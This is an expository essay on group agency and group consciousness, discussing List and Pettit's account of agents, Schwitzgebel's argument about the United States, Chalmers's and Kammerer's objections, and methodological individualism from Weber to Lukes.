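# Whether groups act: individuals, hierarchies and social trends

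## What it means to say that a group acts

Group agency is the idea that a group of people can itself be an agent: that a company, a court or a state can take a view of its situation, pursue goals and act on them, and that this is something more than each member's doing so. Ordinary speech takes the idea for granted. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about how much of that speech is literally true, and grammar gives them little help, because sentences of quite different kinds share one form:

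- The people in the park ran for shelter.
- The bond market judged the budget harshly.
- The company intends to build a new product.

In each sentence, an expression for many people appears where one person's name could, and the verb is one people ordinarily use for a person.

The park sentence is the easy case. In *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, Roelofs discusses a fuller version from the philosopher John Searle, in which the people run under a gazebo because they expect rain and would rather not get wet. A speaker may mean only that each of them expected rain, wanted to keep dry and ran. Roelofs calls this the distributive reading, on which the sentence is equivalent to a series of sentences, each about one person. Other sentences can't be read this way. If the people in the park surrounded the bandstand, no single one of them surrounded it, so the verb applies to them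 only collectively. But a collective verb does not yet imply a further agent, since a ring of people round a bandstand is still just those people standing in certain places.

Claims about the bond market are harder to analyse. Suppose a government announces a budget with heavy borrowing, and the price of its bonds drops by the afternoon. Some traders sold because they thought the budget reckless. Others sold because they expected those traders to sell, or because their fund's rules required it once the price had fallen. A commentator who says that the market judged the budget harshly is describing the drop as if a single mind had caused it. The distributive reading fails here, since some of the sellers may have had no opinion of the budget. The commentator's sentence is usually a harmless metaphor.

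Saying that a company intends to build a product might be shorthand for saying that most of its directors want to build it. It might mean that the directors have settled on a plan together. Or it might mean that the company itself has an intention, which could outlast every director who voted for it. Philosophers dispute whether the last reading is ever true, and whether anyone needs it to explain what companies do. To make progress, they need an account of what an agent is.

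### What an agent is

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 book on group agency is the starting point for much of the later debate, define an agent in general and then ask whether any group fits. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List 2015) gives the definition in three parts. An agent has representations, which are states whose function is to depict how things are around it; goals, which are states whose function is to depict how things are to be; and the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of the goals and in line with the representations. List also calls the two kinds of state "beliefs" and "desires", but defines them only by their role in the system, which neurons, circuits or office procedures could all in principle fill.

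Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the conditions with a simple robot whose one goal is to have the objects on a table top standing upright. Its receptors continually scan the table and register whether each glass, cup or bottle is standing or lying on its side. When a bottle is lying down, the robot registers its size, shape, distance and direction, rolls towards it, grips it and lifts it. For a different bottle in a different place, the robot moves differently but achieves the same result. It therefore not only produces a regular effect but also forms a representation of the particular scene, which shapes what it does next.

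Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which reliably keeps its face to the sun. The sunflower has something like a purpose, but it adjusts only to the changing angle of the light, and Pettit thinks it implausible to count it as an agent. An agent can still make mistakes. In odd lighting, the robot may register a standing cup as a fallen one, which is a failure of representation. It may also represent a cup at the table's edge correctly but then knock it to the floor, which is a failure of action. Pettit requires only that an agent do reasonably well at both representation and action in normal circumstances.

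List accepts that dogs and bats meet these low standards, and that a thermostat might too, in a very basic sense, because it registers the temperature, has a target and switches the heating on and off. The thermostat is a well-known example from Daniel Dennett, who gave the name "intentional stance" to predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. List says that taking this stance towards a thermostat is of little use, because a mechanical explanation is available and works better.

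The definition excludes many collections of people. The shoppers in a supermarket each have goals and beliefs, but nothing about them as a collection serves as a goal or a belief. A firm's sales reports and forecasts, however, might serve as its representations, its approved targets as its goals, and the work of its staff as its capacity to act. The dispute is about whether such things amount to agency or only resemble it. List separates the question of what a group agent is from the question of how a collection of people could organise itself into one.

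### Acting together without forming an agent

A group agent is a group that itself meets the conditions for being an agent, beyond its members each meeting them. Much of what people do in groups doesn't meet this standard, yet is more than a set of separate individual actions. When two people carry a piano downstairs, for example, each adjusts to the other's grip and pace, and neither could describe the job properly without mentioning the other. This is joint action, in which several people act together on a shared goal without thereby forming a further agent. As List points out, the intentions behind the carrying can all belong to the two carriers, and there is no need to suppose that the pair has a single centre of belief and desire of its own.

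Joint action takes more than matching wishes. Roelofs describes five friends who would each like all five of them to go to a bar. None knows that the others feel the same, so nobody makes the first move and they all stay at home. In a similar case, five soldiers share the aim of capturing a bunker, and each has independently discovered a weak spot that a few attackers could break through together. Their communications have failed and none can count on support, so they don't attack. Even when people know what the others want, they may fail to settle on compatible ways of doing their parts, or each may want the result but hope that someone else will bear the burden.

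Philosophers disagree about how closely a joint intention must follow the intentions of the individuals. Margaret Gilbert considers two people who start a task together and then each privately lose the resolve to finish it. Gilbert thinks they still jointly intend to finish until their change of heart becomes public. Michael Bratman holds that a joint intention requires corresponding individual ones. Roelofs sees the appeal of Gilbert's case but sides with Bratman, arguing that what remains when the two lose their resolve is mainly the commitment they made to each other.

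Pettit illustrates the difference between joint action and group agency with people on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. None of them can manage the rescue alone, but it is plain to all of them that a human chain would reach the child, so they form one and succeed together. If there had been a life raft on the sand, or if the same people had been out hiking and found the child on a crumbling cliff, nothing in the group's organisation would have determined its response. We could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have come up with. In Pettit's account, a club, a church or a corporation differs because it has procedures for working out how to pursue its purposes as circumstances change. He describes these procedures as a sort of plan for making plans, and they keep working when the people in the organisation change.

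The fall in bond prices is an aggregate pattern, which belongs under neither heading. An aggregate pattern is a group-level regularity that results from many individual acts and that no one needs to intend or represent. A footpath worn across a lawn is another example. Each walker wants to save half a minute, and the path forms without anyone deciding to make it.

The same people can supply examples of all three. If a company is a group agent, two of its engineers may still carry out a joint action when they repair a machine, and its staff may drift into leaving early on Fridays without anyone planning it. It therefore makes little sense to sort whole groups into fixed types instead of classifying particular instances of behaviour. List adds that joint action is neither sufficient nor logically necessary for group agency, although in practice people often set up organisations by acting jointly.

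### How facts about groups depend on facts about people

Whatever a group does, it does through people, and philosophers have a few terms for the kinds of dependence involved. Facts about a group supervene on facts about individuals when the group-level facts cannot differ unless the individual-level facts differ. Suppose that a committee of nine decides by simple majority and that nobody abstains. With the voting rule fixed, the verdict cannot change from yes to no unless at least one member's vote changes. The reverse does not hold, because a member can change sides when the vote stands at seven to two without changing the verdict.

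The same committee illustrates multiple realisability, in which many different combinations of individual states can produce the same group-level state. Nine people voting yes or no can produce 512 patterns of votes, 256 of which pass the motion. Someone who knows only that the motion passed therefore knows what the committee decided but rather little about how any particular member voted.

A pattern is emergent, in the sense used here, if it arises from interaction among parts and is not present in any one of them. For example, when one driver brakes on a crowded motorway, the driver behind brakes a little harder, and soon a jam travels backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards. The drivers' reactions and the gaps between the cars are enough to explain the jam. Philosophers also use "emergence" in stronger senses, but this one implies no new fundamental forces.

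A hierarchy is an arrangement of roles in which some people have the authority to direct others. In a restaurant kitchen, the head chef sets the menu and tells the sauce cook what to prepare. This authority belongs to the post, so it passes to the next head chef when the current one leaves.

Supervenience, multiple realisability and emergence do not imply agency. A traffic jam supervenes on the positions and speeds of its cars, many different arrangements of cars could realise it, and it is emergent, but nobody considers it an agent.

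### Consciousness, cognition and agency

People who ask whether groups have minds may be asking whether a group is conscious, whether it has cognitive states such as memories and judgments, or whether it is an agent.

Whether a group can be conscious depends on what "conscious" means. List, following David Chalmers, separates awareness from experience. Awareness means having information and being able to access and use it. It makes sense to ask what the FBI is aware of during an investigation, and List accepts that a group agent can have awareness in this sense. He even compares a university in vacation to someone asleep, because its offices are closed, its email is on automatic reply, and it responds only to an emergency such as a scandal in the press. Experience is the felt side of seeing red or being in pain, which Thomas Nagel described by saying that there is something it is like to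 be a bat. Philosophers who argue over group consciousness are generally arguing about experience.

Philosophers disagree about whether groups can be conscious. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists who grant experience to rabbits and strangely built aliens should also grant it to groups spread out in space. List tentatively concludes that group agents lack experience, on the condition that integrated information theory is true. This controversial theory, associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that a system's level of consciousness rises with the degree to which it physically integrates information. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that List rejects group consciousness too quickly, and that groups could, at least in principle, integrate information to the degree that consciousness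 may require. Both sides of this exchange can accept that some groups are agents.

Whether groups have cognitive capacities is a separate debate. In *Recognizing group cognition*, Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010) consider capacities one at a time rather than looking for a general mark of the cognitive. They review studies of group problem solving and group memory, and argue that some capacities people commonly ascribe to individuals belong just as aptly to groups. Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, replies that the claim that a group solved a problem can be true without a group agent over and above the members. Its truth requires only that several agents brought the solution about, even if none of them could have done so alone.

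Whether something is an agent, whether it is conscious and whether it has cognition are separate questions. The table-top robot is an agent by List and Pettit's definition, but accepting this does not commit anyone to saying that it has feelings. One proposal that List examines attributes some consciousness to all information processing. If it were right, many things would be conscious without pursuing any goals. List notes that cognition may also be less demanding than agency. A couple who prompt each other to piece together the details of an old holiday might count as remembering as a pair without having any goals as a pair.

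The step from agency to cognition is the shortest, because an agent by definition has representations. If every representation counts as a cognitive state, any group agent has cognitive states. If cognition requires more, such as reasoning or a fairly rich memory, a simple agent might have none.

Definitions can also settle the question in advance. Deborah Tollefsen, whom List quotes, observes that a notion of agency that includes consciousness rules groups out from the start. Similarly, the "headache criterion" holds that a thing that could not have a headache has no mind, and it seems implausible that a group could have a headache. But a headache is an experience, and denying that a company could have one leaves open whether it can remember a contract or pursue a goal.

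## The objection David Chalmers suggested to group minds

In about 2013, David Chalmers, whose distinction between awareness and experience List relies on, emailed Eric Schwitzgebel an objection to Schwitzgebel's argument that the United States is probably conscious. The objection was a precise version of the idea that whatever a group can do, it can do because of the abilities of the people in it.

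### Rabbits, antheads and the United States

Materialism, as Schwitzgebel uses the term, is the view that everything consists of material stuff that is not itself mental. On this view, if a person has experiences and a bowl of chicken soup has none, the difference must lie in how their material is organised. Schwitzgebel argues that most materialists already hold two opinions which together make it hard to deny that the United States has experiences in addition to those of its residents.

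Schwitzgebel's argument uses two claims. The first is that rabbits are conscious, which would mean that consciousness needs neither language nor much intelligence. The second is that aliens who behaved as we do would be conscious even if their insides were nothing like ours. He imagines visitors from a planet near Antares who look like woolly mammoths, learn our language, take jobs and love Shakespeare. Their heads and humps contain ten million tiny insects instead of neurons. Each insect has its own senses and nervous system, but none comes close to human intelligence or knows who Shakespeare was. The insects' interactions produce the mammoth's conversation. A materialist who counts these "antheads" as conscious has accepted that a conscious being can consist of many separate animals.

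Schwitzgebel then asks whether the United States has the kind of organisation that materialists think matters, starting with the quantity of information. A human brain has about a hundred billion neurons with around a thousand connections each, or a hundred trillion in total. The United States has about three hundred million people, and a human eye has about a hundred million light receptors. Most of what Americans look at is the work of other people. If one three-hundredth of this stimulation counts as information passing from person to person, the total is again a hundred trillion connections. The estimate is generous, since people attend to very little of what reaches their eyes, though Schwitzgebel thinks similar points apply to signals between neurons.

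Schwitzgebel accepts that a large quantity of information is not enough for consciousness, because an enormous download would not be conscious. But the United States also uses its information to pursue goals and keep track of itself. Its army goes around mountains, its Census Bureau counts its residents, and it watches space for dangerous asteroids. Schwitzgebel doubts that a hamster shows more intelligence or coordination.

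### What Chalmers suggested

Schwitzgebel emailed prominent philosophers about the idea that the United States is conscious. In a blog post, *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014), he reports that about half of those who answered did not rule it out. Chalmers, who is not a materialist, objected that the United States can do many complicated things, but perhaps mostly because its people can, and only slightly because of the functional relationships between them. If so, it might lack consciousness.

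Chalmers did not endorse this objection, as Schwitzgebel says in the 2015 paper and again in the blog post, where he adds that Chalmers stressed the point to him. Schwitzgebel repeats the disclaimer in his later book, *The Weirdness of the World*, and leaves the objection and his replies almost unchanged. The objection concerned consciousness, in the sense of experience. Chalmers was not denying that the United States has goals or acts on them. As Schwitzgebel reports it, the objection does not mention hierarchies, so it leaves open whether a chain of command would count as a relationship between people or as a way for a few people to use their own abilities.

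Michael, a commenter on the blog post, gave a similar example. Suppose the United States behaves as if it is aware that Osama bin Laden is living in a compound in Abbottabad. Nobody finds this awareness mysterious, because some particular Americans know where he is.

Schwitzgebel illustrates the appeal of the objection with what he calls a two-seater homunculus. He replaces the ten million insects in one of the mammoths with two tiny people, who sit in its hump, talk constantly and steer it together. When someone asks the mammoth about *Hamlet*, one passenger understands the question, remembers the play and thinks of an answer, and the other agrees and works the mouth. All the difficult thinking happens inside one head or the other. The passengers' conversation keeps them from steering the mammoth in different directions but adds little else. Schwitzgebel finds it plausible that each passenger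 has a stream of experience and the mammoth has none of its own.

The two-seater might behave just like an anthead, so anyone who judges the two cases differently must think that the source of a creature's abilities matters, as well as what it can do. Perhaps the United States is like the two-seater, but with three hundred million seats.

### The principle and the two claims it needs

Schwitzgebel thinks that the objection depends on a general principle. The complex cognitive capacities of a conscious organism, or at least the ones that make it conscious, must come largely from the functional relationships between its subsystems and not from what the subsystems can do themselves. To exclude the United States, a defender of the principle needs two claims:

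- (a) The United States has no such complex capacities that come largely from the functional relationships between people.
- (b) No conscious organism could have the capacities it needs for consciousness largely because of the capacities of its subsystems.

Because (a) is restricted to capacities that make an organism conscious, only those capacities can provide counterexamples. For example, a stock market that sets prices better than any trader could would be a problem for (a) only if setting prices could help to make a country conscious.

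### Do a nation's abilities come from its people?

Schwitzgebel replies briefly that (a) is a sweeping negative claim, which a single counterexample would refute, and he calls it a risky bet without solid evidence. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but he does not work through an example of a national capacity that comes mostly from relationships between people.

Max Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* has better examples, although Kramer is answering List. Long-term couples often leave some of their remembering to each other, so what they can recall together depends on who asks whom. Soldiers in a platoon keep telling each other where the enemy is and what supplies remain, which gives the unit a fuller picture than any one soldier has. In both cases, interaction contributes to the group's cognition. But these groups are small, and (a) is about a nation. The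 examples also show only that members depend on each other, not that their relationships account for most of the group's cognition, since each soldier still has to be able to recognise a tank.

Kramer also suggests that a group could be aware of the most common age among its members when each member knows only his or her own. It is hard to see how, because if nobody collects the ages, nothing in the group can use the answer, and if somebody does, that person knows it too. Similarly, a national census takes many people to carry out, but individual people end up knowing the total.

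List quotes Chalmers's suggestion with approval, as one of three reasons for thinking that group agents have almost no experience. He restates it in terms of integrated information theory. Roughly, one measures a system's integration by dividing it in two, randomising one half, and seeing how unpredictable the other half becomes. If some division leaves both halves largely undisturbed, the system is poorly integrated. List thinks most organisations would divide easily, because their departments mostly operate independently. Even a board of directors would keep much of its functioning if a random process replaced part of it. He expects a typical group agent to score far below a rat or a mouse.

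Kramer answers that this depends on the group and the task. A tennis player whose doubles partner started moving at random would have to cover the whole court. Neither philosopher gives a figure, because calculating one would require a complete wiring diagram of the group. List's version also changes the question slightly. Two brilliant people who listen intently to everything the other says affect each other a great deal, so they may be well integrated, but they might still do most of their thinking separately.

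List's long-standing collaborator Pettit is more sympathetic to group consciousness. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Pettit endorses a mild form of it in a 2018 article, though Schwitzgebel finds it unclear exactly what Pettit is committed to.

### Could a conscious being owe its abilities to its parts?

Schwitzgebel considers (b) even bolder than (a). A rabbit can spot a snake very quickly, and this ability presumably contributes to its visual experience. Yet the rabbit may have this ability largely because its visual subsystems detect the snake and pass the result to the rest of the animal, which then reacts.

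Some theories of human consciousness treat this arrangement as normal. According to global workspace theory, the mind contains many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when it enters a "workspace" that makes it available to all of them. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026), Schwitzgebel still describes these processes as working largely in isolation. One of them, for example, turns sound into recognisable speech. If the theory is right, people are conscious even though subsystems do most of their cognitive work. Schwitzgebel is therefore willing to grant (a) for the sake of argument. If Americans do the country's thinking separately, then broadcast their results and compete for influence, the country looks rather like a human mind, at least when described this abstractly.

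This reply is weaker than it looks. In global workspace theory, specialised processes do most of the processing, but consciousness lies in the broadcasting, which is a relationship between those processes. A defender of Chalmers's principle can therefore accept the theory and hold that the capacity that makes a person conscious is relational. But the defender can then no longer exclude the United States by pointing out how much its citizens do on their own. Excluding it would depend on whether the country has anything like a workspace, and List accepts that a group could in principle have one.

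The rabbit example depends on what counts as a part. If the parts of the rabbit's visual system are neurons, none of which can spot a snake alone, the ability comes from relationships between parts, as the principle requires. But if the parts of the United States are also neurons, instead of citizens, everything it does comes from relationships between parts too. John Gregg, another commenter on the blog post, argued that a functionalist, who thinks that mental states depend on what a system's states do and not on what it is made of, has no principled way to separate the processing within citizens from the processing between them. Information may flow less freely between people than within them, but that is a difference of degree.

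The objection therefore needs a reason to treat people as the parts of a nation but neurons as the parts of a rabbit. One possible reason is that people are conscious and neurons aren't. This would turn the objection into an "anti-nesting" principle, the principle that a conscious being cannot have conscious parts.

Schwitzgebel also denies that the two-seater is a good guide to nations, because it has only two parts that exchange information slowly, while the United States has three hundred million that exchange it on a massive scale. But the number of parts can't make the difference by itself, since a mammoth with a thousand passengers, each able to drive it alone, would be no better a candidate for consciousness than the two-seater. It matters more whether the mammoth can do anything that depends on how its passengers are connected.

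### What "largely in virtue of" could mean

In Schwitzgebel's wording, the capacities of the United States arise "largely in virtue of" those of its people. The simplest reading is that most of the processing happens inside people. On Schwitzgebel's rough figures, there are about three hundred million times as many connections inside Americans as between them. But read this way, the objection would also imply that brains aren't conscious, because far more chemical events happen inside a neuron than signals leave it. One could reply that the chemistry isn't cognitive, but then one needs an account of which processes are.

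A better reading is about what would happen if we simplified the members but kept their relationships, and then if we kept the members but cut their relationships.

| System and its parts | Keep the relationships, simplify the parts | Keep the parts, cut the relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Anthead: insects | Abilities survive if simple devices send the same signals | Abilities disappear |
| Two-seater: passengers | Abilities disappear | Either passenger could still drive |
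| United States: people | Abilities disappear | National abilities disappear |
| Rabbit spotting a snake: visual system and the rest of the brain | Ability disappears | Visual system may register the snake, but the rabbit does not react |

The United States resembles the two-seater in the first test, because there would be no spying or diplomacy if simple relays replaced all Americans. It also resembles the anthead in the second, because three hundred million capable people who could not communicate would have no army, census or system for watching asteroids. It is therefore misleading to say that the country's abilities come mostly from its members and only slightly from their relationships. The country needs both, and asking which contributes more is like asking whether length or width contributes more to a field's area.

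The first test is hard to carry out cleanly. If "relationships" means who is in contact with whom, one can keep them while making every member stupid, but then no meaningful communication passes between the members. If it includes how each person responds to what others say, a replacement must respond in the same ways, so it can't be simple. Chalmers's phrase "functional relationships" suggests the second meaning. On that meaning, one cannot fully separate what people can do from how they are related.

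The second test, the substitution test, has a different limitation. Many groups pass it without being minds. The two people carrying a piano downstairs would drop it if neither could see, hear or feel what the other was doing, but they are only acting jointly. The test can therefore undermine the claim that relationships contribute little, but it cannot show that a group is conscious or an agent.

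### Kammerer's refinement

François Kammerer also suspects that a nation borrows its intelligence from its members, but for a different reason. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, starts from a problem with simple anti-nesting principles, on which no conscious being can have conscious parts. Ned Block had imagined tiny conscious creatures entering someone's brain and doing the work of neurons. On such a principle, even one of these creatures would make its host unconscious, though the host kept talking and acting as before.

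Kammerer proposes a narrower principle, which applies to a whole whose organisation would normally give it a certain conscious state. The whole lacks that state if two conditions are both met. First, some part plays a role that requires it to have conscious mental states about the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is or should do. Second, the whole would lose that organisation if no part played such a role.

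Suppose that the United States denounces an invasion. Its officials have to think about the United States, what it has promised and what it ought to do. If they had no idea that they belonged to a country, they would not issue the denunciation. Because the officials have these thoughts and the denunciation depends on them, on Kammerer's view the country itself does not consciously disapprove of anything. The insects in an anthead, by contrast, have no thoughts about the mammoth-like animal they are part of, and neurons could do their job. The creature in Block's example might know all about its host, but an ordinary neuron could replace it. Kammerer can therefore allow that the anthead and the host are conscious.

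The principle also avoids Schwitzgebel's reply about global workspaces. Kammerer disqualifies the United States because its members can think about it, but nobody supposes that the specialised processes in a human mind have conscious thoughts about the person they belong to.

The principle applies to particular conscious states, so it does not always rule out consciousness in the whole creature. Suppose that the tiny creatures make their host talk about a theorem too difficult for any human to understand. Kammerer says that the host remains conscious, and may hear the words, but has no conscious thoughts about the theorem. He defends this on grounds of simplicity, arguing that we should not ascribe consciousness to something if the mental states of others already explain its behaviour, which is why nobody thinks that a puppet means what it seems to say.

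Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls this the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has encountered, but raises three concerns. One is that the principle still allows some groups of people to be conscious, and Schwitzgebel chose the United States only as the most plausible example. The principle might even allow the United States to be conscious. Schwitzgebel uses the name for a scattered object made up of the country's people and perhaps their computers and roads, but not its terrain. Americans who think about "the United States" may instead have a government, a nation or a territory in mind. If nobody has thoughts about the scattered object, Kammerer's conditions do not apply to it.

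Another concern is that a group's consciousness could depend on its members' moods. Schwitzgebel imagines Leo, who processes video from part of the Tonga Trench for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo knows nothing about the group. On Tuesday, he learns about it but carries on as before. On Wednesday, he is depressed and almost stops, continuing only because the group would otherwise lose its view of the trench. His work now seems to require his thought about the group, so the group stops seeing the trench. On Thursday, he feels better, and the group sees it again. Yet the group's processing and behaviour have been the same all week.

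Kammerer could naturally answer that processing video does not require thoughts about the group, as Leo showed on Monday. But Schwitzgebel anticipates this answer, noting that on standard functionalist views, one can break any task down into simple steps, none of which requires consciousness. If "required" means that nothing else could do the job, hardly any role will meet the condition, and the principle may no longer exclude the United States. Kammerer needs a meaning between this strict one and a looser one, and it is not obvious what that would be.

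Schwitzgebel's third concern is about simplicity. If we should drop a higher-level explanation whenever a lower-level one is available, that rule also counts against human consciousness, because we could in principle explain what people do in terms of their cells. Applying the rule only to groups would need a separate justification. Group explanations can also be simpler. Saying that an army landed at a particular beach because the beach offered the clearest route to the capital is much shorter than explaining the motives of every general, sergeant and private.

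Kramer thinks these criticisms succeed. They do seem to show that the principle needs more work, but the puppet is still a good example of why it is reasonable to hesitate before ascribing a thought to something when all the understanding behind it belongs to someone else.

### Why a reducible state can still be real

Chalmers's objection is easy to confuse with a simpler one, that a nation's states are just the states and activities of its people and therefore aren't real. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel grants that everything the United States represents or does may reduce to what its people and other parts do. He replies that if materialism is true, everything a person thinks or does likewise reduces to the activity of cells, yet people are still conscious.

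Physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules, and nobody infers that gases have no temperature. But physicists gave up the luminiferous ether because they concluded that nothing filled the role they had given it. To show that a group state is unreal in this way, one would have to show that nothing in the group does what such a state is supposed to do. Finding out how people produce the state does not show this, and may show that something in the group does fill that role.

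Chalmers's objection is about which lower-level facts support a capacity. Both answers to that question are compatible with reduction, so the objection does not rely on the mistake. It allows a conscious state to reduce entirely to relationships between neurons, since those are relationships between parts.

### From consciousness to agency

Chalmers's objection counts against group agents only if an agent's representations and goals must come largely from relationships between its parts. List and Pettit's definition doesn't require this, and it would be an odd requirement. Suppose Pettit's table-top robot gets a new camera that works out by itself which bottles have fallen over. The robot's representations now come largely from one part, but it is still an agent, because those representations guide its wheels and grip.

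Similarly, when a company relies on one gifted forecaster, her forecast can serve as the company's representation of next year's sales if purchasing, hiring and production follow it. This shows, without any theory of consciousness, that the agency version of (b) is false. List uses Chalmers's suggestion to argue against group experience, but he still counts firms and courts as agents.

For agency, it matters more whether a goal or representation belongs to the group or only to a member. If the two passengers in the mammoth decide each morning where to go, the goals are theirs and the mammoth is a vehicle. But suppose each pair of passengers inherits a logbook with a destination, a map and rules for settling disagreements, corrects the map, and hands the book on. The mammoth might then keep heading for a place that neither of its current passengers would have chosen, and change course when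 someone corrected the map. One could reasonably argue that the mammoth had a goal of its own, even though its passengers did all the difficult thinking and nobody had reason to think it felt anything.

Kammerer's principle changes even more when one applies it to agency. On his view, members' thoughts about the whole count against group consciousness, but such thoughts are often part of how an organisation acts. A director who asks what the company should do, given its contracts and existing plans, helps it pursue its goals consistently. Kammerer's appeal to simplicity is harder to dismiss. If the directors' thoughts about the company explain everything it does, there may be no reason to attribute thoughts or goals to the company itself. This worry is behind Robert Rupert's argument that group mental states are redundant.

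## Explaining what groups do by what individuals do

Rupert's argument is a recent version of methodological individualism, the old demand in the social sciences that we explain what groups do by what individuals do. Hardly anyone denies that groups consist of individuals, as defenders of this view often point out, but that fact does not tell us how to explain anything.

### What exists and what explains

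Ontological individualism is the claim that the social world contains only individuals and the relations between them. According to *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism, Volume 2*, the philosopher Daniel Little considers this trivially true but rejects two claims that individualists tend to add. One is that we can define every social concept in terms that refer only to individuals. The other is that we have to explain social facts in such terms.

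The claim about definitions is hard to defend. The philosopher Ian Jarvie wrote that "army" is merely a plural of "soldier". Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, accepts that statements about an army are true only because statements about soldiers are true, but denies that the two kinds of statement mean the same thing. Facts about soldiers also depend on facts about armies, because nobody could be a soldier if there were no armies.

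Even ontological individualism needs careful wording. Lukes calls it a truism that institutions consist of people plus rules and roles, but he objects to the slogan that only individuals are real. If the slogan means that we can observe individuals but not institutions, it is false, because we can observe a court's procedure but not a criminal's motives.

Someone can accept that only individuals exist without thinking that every explanation has to be about them. Violent crime fell sharply in the United States during the 1990s. Individuals committed the crimes, but researchers looked for the cause of the fall by comparing whole cities. New York and San Francisco had very different approaches to policing and similar falls in crime, which counts against policing strategy as the cause. If the researchers concluded that crime fell because there were fewer young men, they would have learned something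 important without knowing what any offender was thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, which discusses this debate, adds that the offenders' motives might be too varied to explain anything further.

Philosophers often combine individualism about what exists with holism about explanation, the view that some good explanations must be given at the level of the group. Hansson Wahlberg (2017), in *Why the social sciences are irreducible*, describes the standard argument for this combination. According to this argument, each particular social object is identical with some collection of individuals, but the properties social scientists ascribe to such objects are multiply realisable, so no science of individuals could replace the social sciences.

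### From Weber to Watkins

The classic statement of methodological individualism is in Max Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922). Weber did not mind people saying that a state makes plans or that a company suffers losses, but in sociology he regarded such bodies as "solely the resultants and modes of organization of the particular acts" of individuals. He defined an organisation by the people who enforce its rules.

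Weber argued that we can understand actions in a way that we cannot understand other events. Coughing is mere behaviour, but apologising afterwards is an action, and we understand it once we know why the person did it. Weber thought that only individuals have such motives, so he concluded that sociologists must begin with individuals. Thomas Hobbes proposed to consider people as if they had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, with no ties to each other, whereas Weber's view allows people's motives to be entirely social. But Weber's view assumes that groups have no intentions of their own, which defenders of group agency deny.

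The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* contrasts Weber with his contemporary Émile Durkheim, who told sociologists to look for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, not in the minds of individuals.

The economist Friedrich Hayek adopted Weber's approach. He wrote that there is "no other way toward an understanding of social phenomena" than through the actions individuals direct at other people, guided by how they expect those people to behave. These actions can produce results that nobody intended. In a 1942 paper, Hayek described how a path forms in the woods as each walker takes the easiest route and makes it slightly easier for the next. He also had a political reason for focusing on individuals. Shoppers respond to the prices in front of them, not to the inflation rate, and Hayek feared that economists who thought only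 in terms of such economy-wide figures would overestimate their ability to control the economy.

Karl Popper kept the rule but gave up Weber's reason for it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he wrote that "we should never be satisfied by an explanation in terms of so-called 'collectives'". But he held that the social sciences explain, predict and test in the same way as the natural sciences, and that understanding plays no special role in them. If social scientists are only looking for causes, it is no longer clear why they should stop at individual people rather than go on to reactions that people cannot put into words, or to the evolutionary history of those reactions.

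Popper left most of the defence to his former student J. W. N. Watkins. In a 1957 article, Watkins called individual people the "ultimate constituents" of the social world, and assumed that they behave fairly sensibly, given what they are like and how they see their circumstances. He accepted that economists could explain inflation by full employment, but called this a "half-way" explanation. For a "rock-bottom" explanation, they would have to deduce the inflation from the "dispositions, beliefs, resources and inter-relations of individuals". The individuals could remain anonymous, so an economist would not need to know what any particular shopper believed.

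Lukes observes that Watkins's statement about ultimate constituents merely repeats the truism that society consists of people. The demand for rock-bottom explanations does not follow from it. The sociologist Lars Udehn adds that being able to explain something in terms of individuals does not mean we should, and that a half-way explanation may be all we need. Watkins also asked readers to choose between human beings as the only "moving agents in history" and superhuman agents or forces. This leaves out List and Pettit's group agents, which supervene on what their members do and can act only through those members.

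In the 1980s, Jon Elster gave methodological individualism a more practical defence. Some Marxists had claimed that capitalists keep a "reserve army of the unemployed" in order to hold wages down. Each firm would have to stop hiring while extra workers were still profitable, and its rivals would get most of the benefit of the lower wages. Even if a reserve army benefits capitalists as a class, each of them has a reason to keep hiring. This is a good argument for checking people's incentives before saying that a group has a purpose. It does not show that every explanation must mention incentives, and it does not address whether firms are group agents, because the "individuals" in the example are mostly firms.

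### The bank teller

Lukes takes an example from Maurice Mandelbaum, who defended holism in the 1950s. A visitor from Mars watches a man mark a piece of paper that another man has handed him through iron bars. The Martian could record every movement without understanding what is happening. Then someone explains that the man marking the paper is a bank teller certifying a withdrawal slip. This explanation is about an individual, but it makes sense only to someone who knows what a bank is.

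Many facts about individuals are like this, and Lukes arranges them according to how much of society they presuppose.

| Facts about a person | What they presuppose | Explanations that use such facts |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, brain states | Nothing about consciousness or society | Hans Eysenck's attempt to trace political attitudes to the nervous system |
| Aggression, gratification | Consciousness, but no social group | Thomas Hobbes's appeal to appetites and aversions |
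| Cooperation, power, esteem | A social setting, but no particular institution | George Homans's account of elementary social behaviour |
| Cashing cheques, saluting, voting | Particular kinds of institution | Most works of history and sociology |

Lukes presents individualists with a dilemma. If they refuse to mention anything that presupposes an institution, they have to reject most everyday explanations and most of those in sociology and anthropology. They would also need to show how brain states or basic drives could account for banks and armies, which nobody has come close to doing. But if they allow facts about cashing cheques and saluting, their explanations still rely on institutions, which have "merely been swept under the carpet", as Lukes puts it. He sees little point in letting people talk about the bank teller but not the bank.

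In an endnote to the 1957 article, Watkins had discussed Mandelbaum's conclusion that there are societal facts that constrain individuals from outside. Watkins saw no conflict with his own view, because apart from its physical ingredients, the social environment that frustrates a person consists of other people with their habits, loyalties and rivalries. This reply works if the question is what exists. But Lukes's difficulty is about description, and describing the habits of a bank's staff, such as checking accounts and certifying withdrawals, still requires social terms.

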